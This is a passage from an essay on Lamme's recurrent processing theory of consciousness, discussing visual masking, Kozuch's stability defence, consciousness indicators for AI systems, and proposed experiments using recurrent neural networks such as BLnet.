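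Kozuch offers a different defence, arguing that recurrent processing produces awareness only if it results in a stable representation. Other parts of the system must be able to use the representation as a sign that something is there, even when it is disturbed. Two opposite offsets may instead leave competing groups of cells suppressing one another until the brain settles on an interpretation.

This is plausible, but Kozuch's main evidence that the first offset is unstable is that a later line can still change it, which is the effect the theory needs to explain. A separate measure of stability would make the defence much stronger.

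A mask might prevent awareness by keeping the target's representation unstable, even while recurrent signals continue. Representations can stabilise without top-down feedback, as they do in the attractor layer of Tang and colleagues. A modeller could test a network's stability by disturbing its state at different times and checking whether a readout still identifies the target. This wouldn't test whether stability produces awareness.

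Michel and Doerig do not claim that rival theories escape the problem. Workspace theorists, for example, would have to reconcile an effect that lasts 450 ms with their estimate that information becomes widely available at about 300 ms.

### Recurrence as an indicator

Some researchers assess AI systems by looking for "indicators", features that are important in theories of consciousness. *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, a 2025 journal paper, develops this approach. It follows a longer 2023 report that derives two indicators from Lamme's theory. The first is that the parts of a system that process its inputs use recurrence, and the second is that these parts produce organised, integrated representations of a scene, with objects separated from their background and arranged in space.

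Meeting the indicators raises the probability that a system is conscious, but doesn't settle whether it is. The size of the increase depends on how closely the system's processes resemble those in the theory, how likely the theory is to be true, and how likely it is that the right computation can make a machine conscious at all.

A system meets the 2023 report's recurrence indicator if its algorithm applies the same operations repeatedly, even if it is a deep feedforward network whose layers share weights. The report defines recurrence by the algorithm because a network run on a computer usually isn't physically recurrent as a brain is. In a brain, the same cells process a signal repeatedly, but a computer running BLnet usually has no component that corresponds permanently to one unit. Lamme told the team that his theory allows this reading. An unrolled BLnet would therefore meet the indicator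 if its layers shared weights, but not if they had learned separate ones.

Others read the theory differently. *From cacophony to hierarchy* treats the pattern of causal connections as part of what matters for consciousness, and infers that a purely feedforward network would remain unconscious however intelligent it became. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) includes a "pure" version of recurrent processing theory, in which any system that repeatedly reprocesses information is potentially conscious, whatever the information is about. Under this version, even a tiny network with lateral connections would be potentially conscious.

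A masking experiment adds almost no evidence about whether a network meets the recurrence indicator, because a modeller can see from the code whether it has recurrent connections. Masking might show that the network uses these connections, but removing them would show this more directly. A human-like masking curve could also be misleading, because a modeller can train a network to imitate people's responses.

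Masking could provide more evidence about the indicator for organised scenes. If a mask removed the difference between a network's responses to figure and background but left its initial response intact, the network would resemble monkey V1 in a way that matters to Lamme. Existing masking simulations mostly test categorisation. Even with a figure-ground test, the main evidence for the indicator would be that the network organises unmasked scenes. Masking would help show when the network does this and which signals it needs.

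### What a defender can claim

Lamme's theory includes an explanation of why people fail to see masked targets. A defender of the theory can use a network to test parts of that explanation, even if the network isn't aware.

A modeller could train a network with both lateral and top-down connections to categorise objects and to separate figures from backgrounds. If Lamme is right, a mask at a suitable SOA should disrupt figure-ground separation more than categorisation, and removing the top-down connections should have a similar effect. The modeller could then measure how much of the recurrent signal about each target remains after the mask, and compare this with visibility ratings from people who saw the same pictures.

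The important comparison would be between pictures that people categorise equally well. If the recurrent signal that survives the mask predicted which of these pictures people rated as more visible, and the network's first response did not, the result would favour Lamme's account of human masking. The link to awareness would come from these ratings, while the network would provide a measure of recurrent processing that is very hard to obtain from a human brain.

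A stricter test could use an experiment that Kozuch cites. Magnetic stimulation of early visual areas 100 to 140 ms after a mask prevented the mask from hiding the target. Kozuch suggests that the pulse interrupted recurrent processing of the mask but not of the target. A modeller could briefly suppress the first layer of a network after the mask and see whether the target's signal recovers. It should recover only at certain delays. The modeller should use other data to set the length of a time step. If suppression at every delay only made recognition worse, the network would lack something that the human visual system has, even if its masking curve fitted well.
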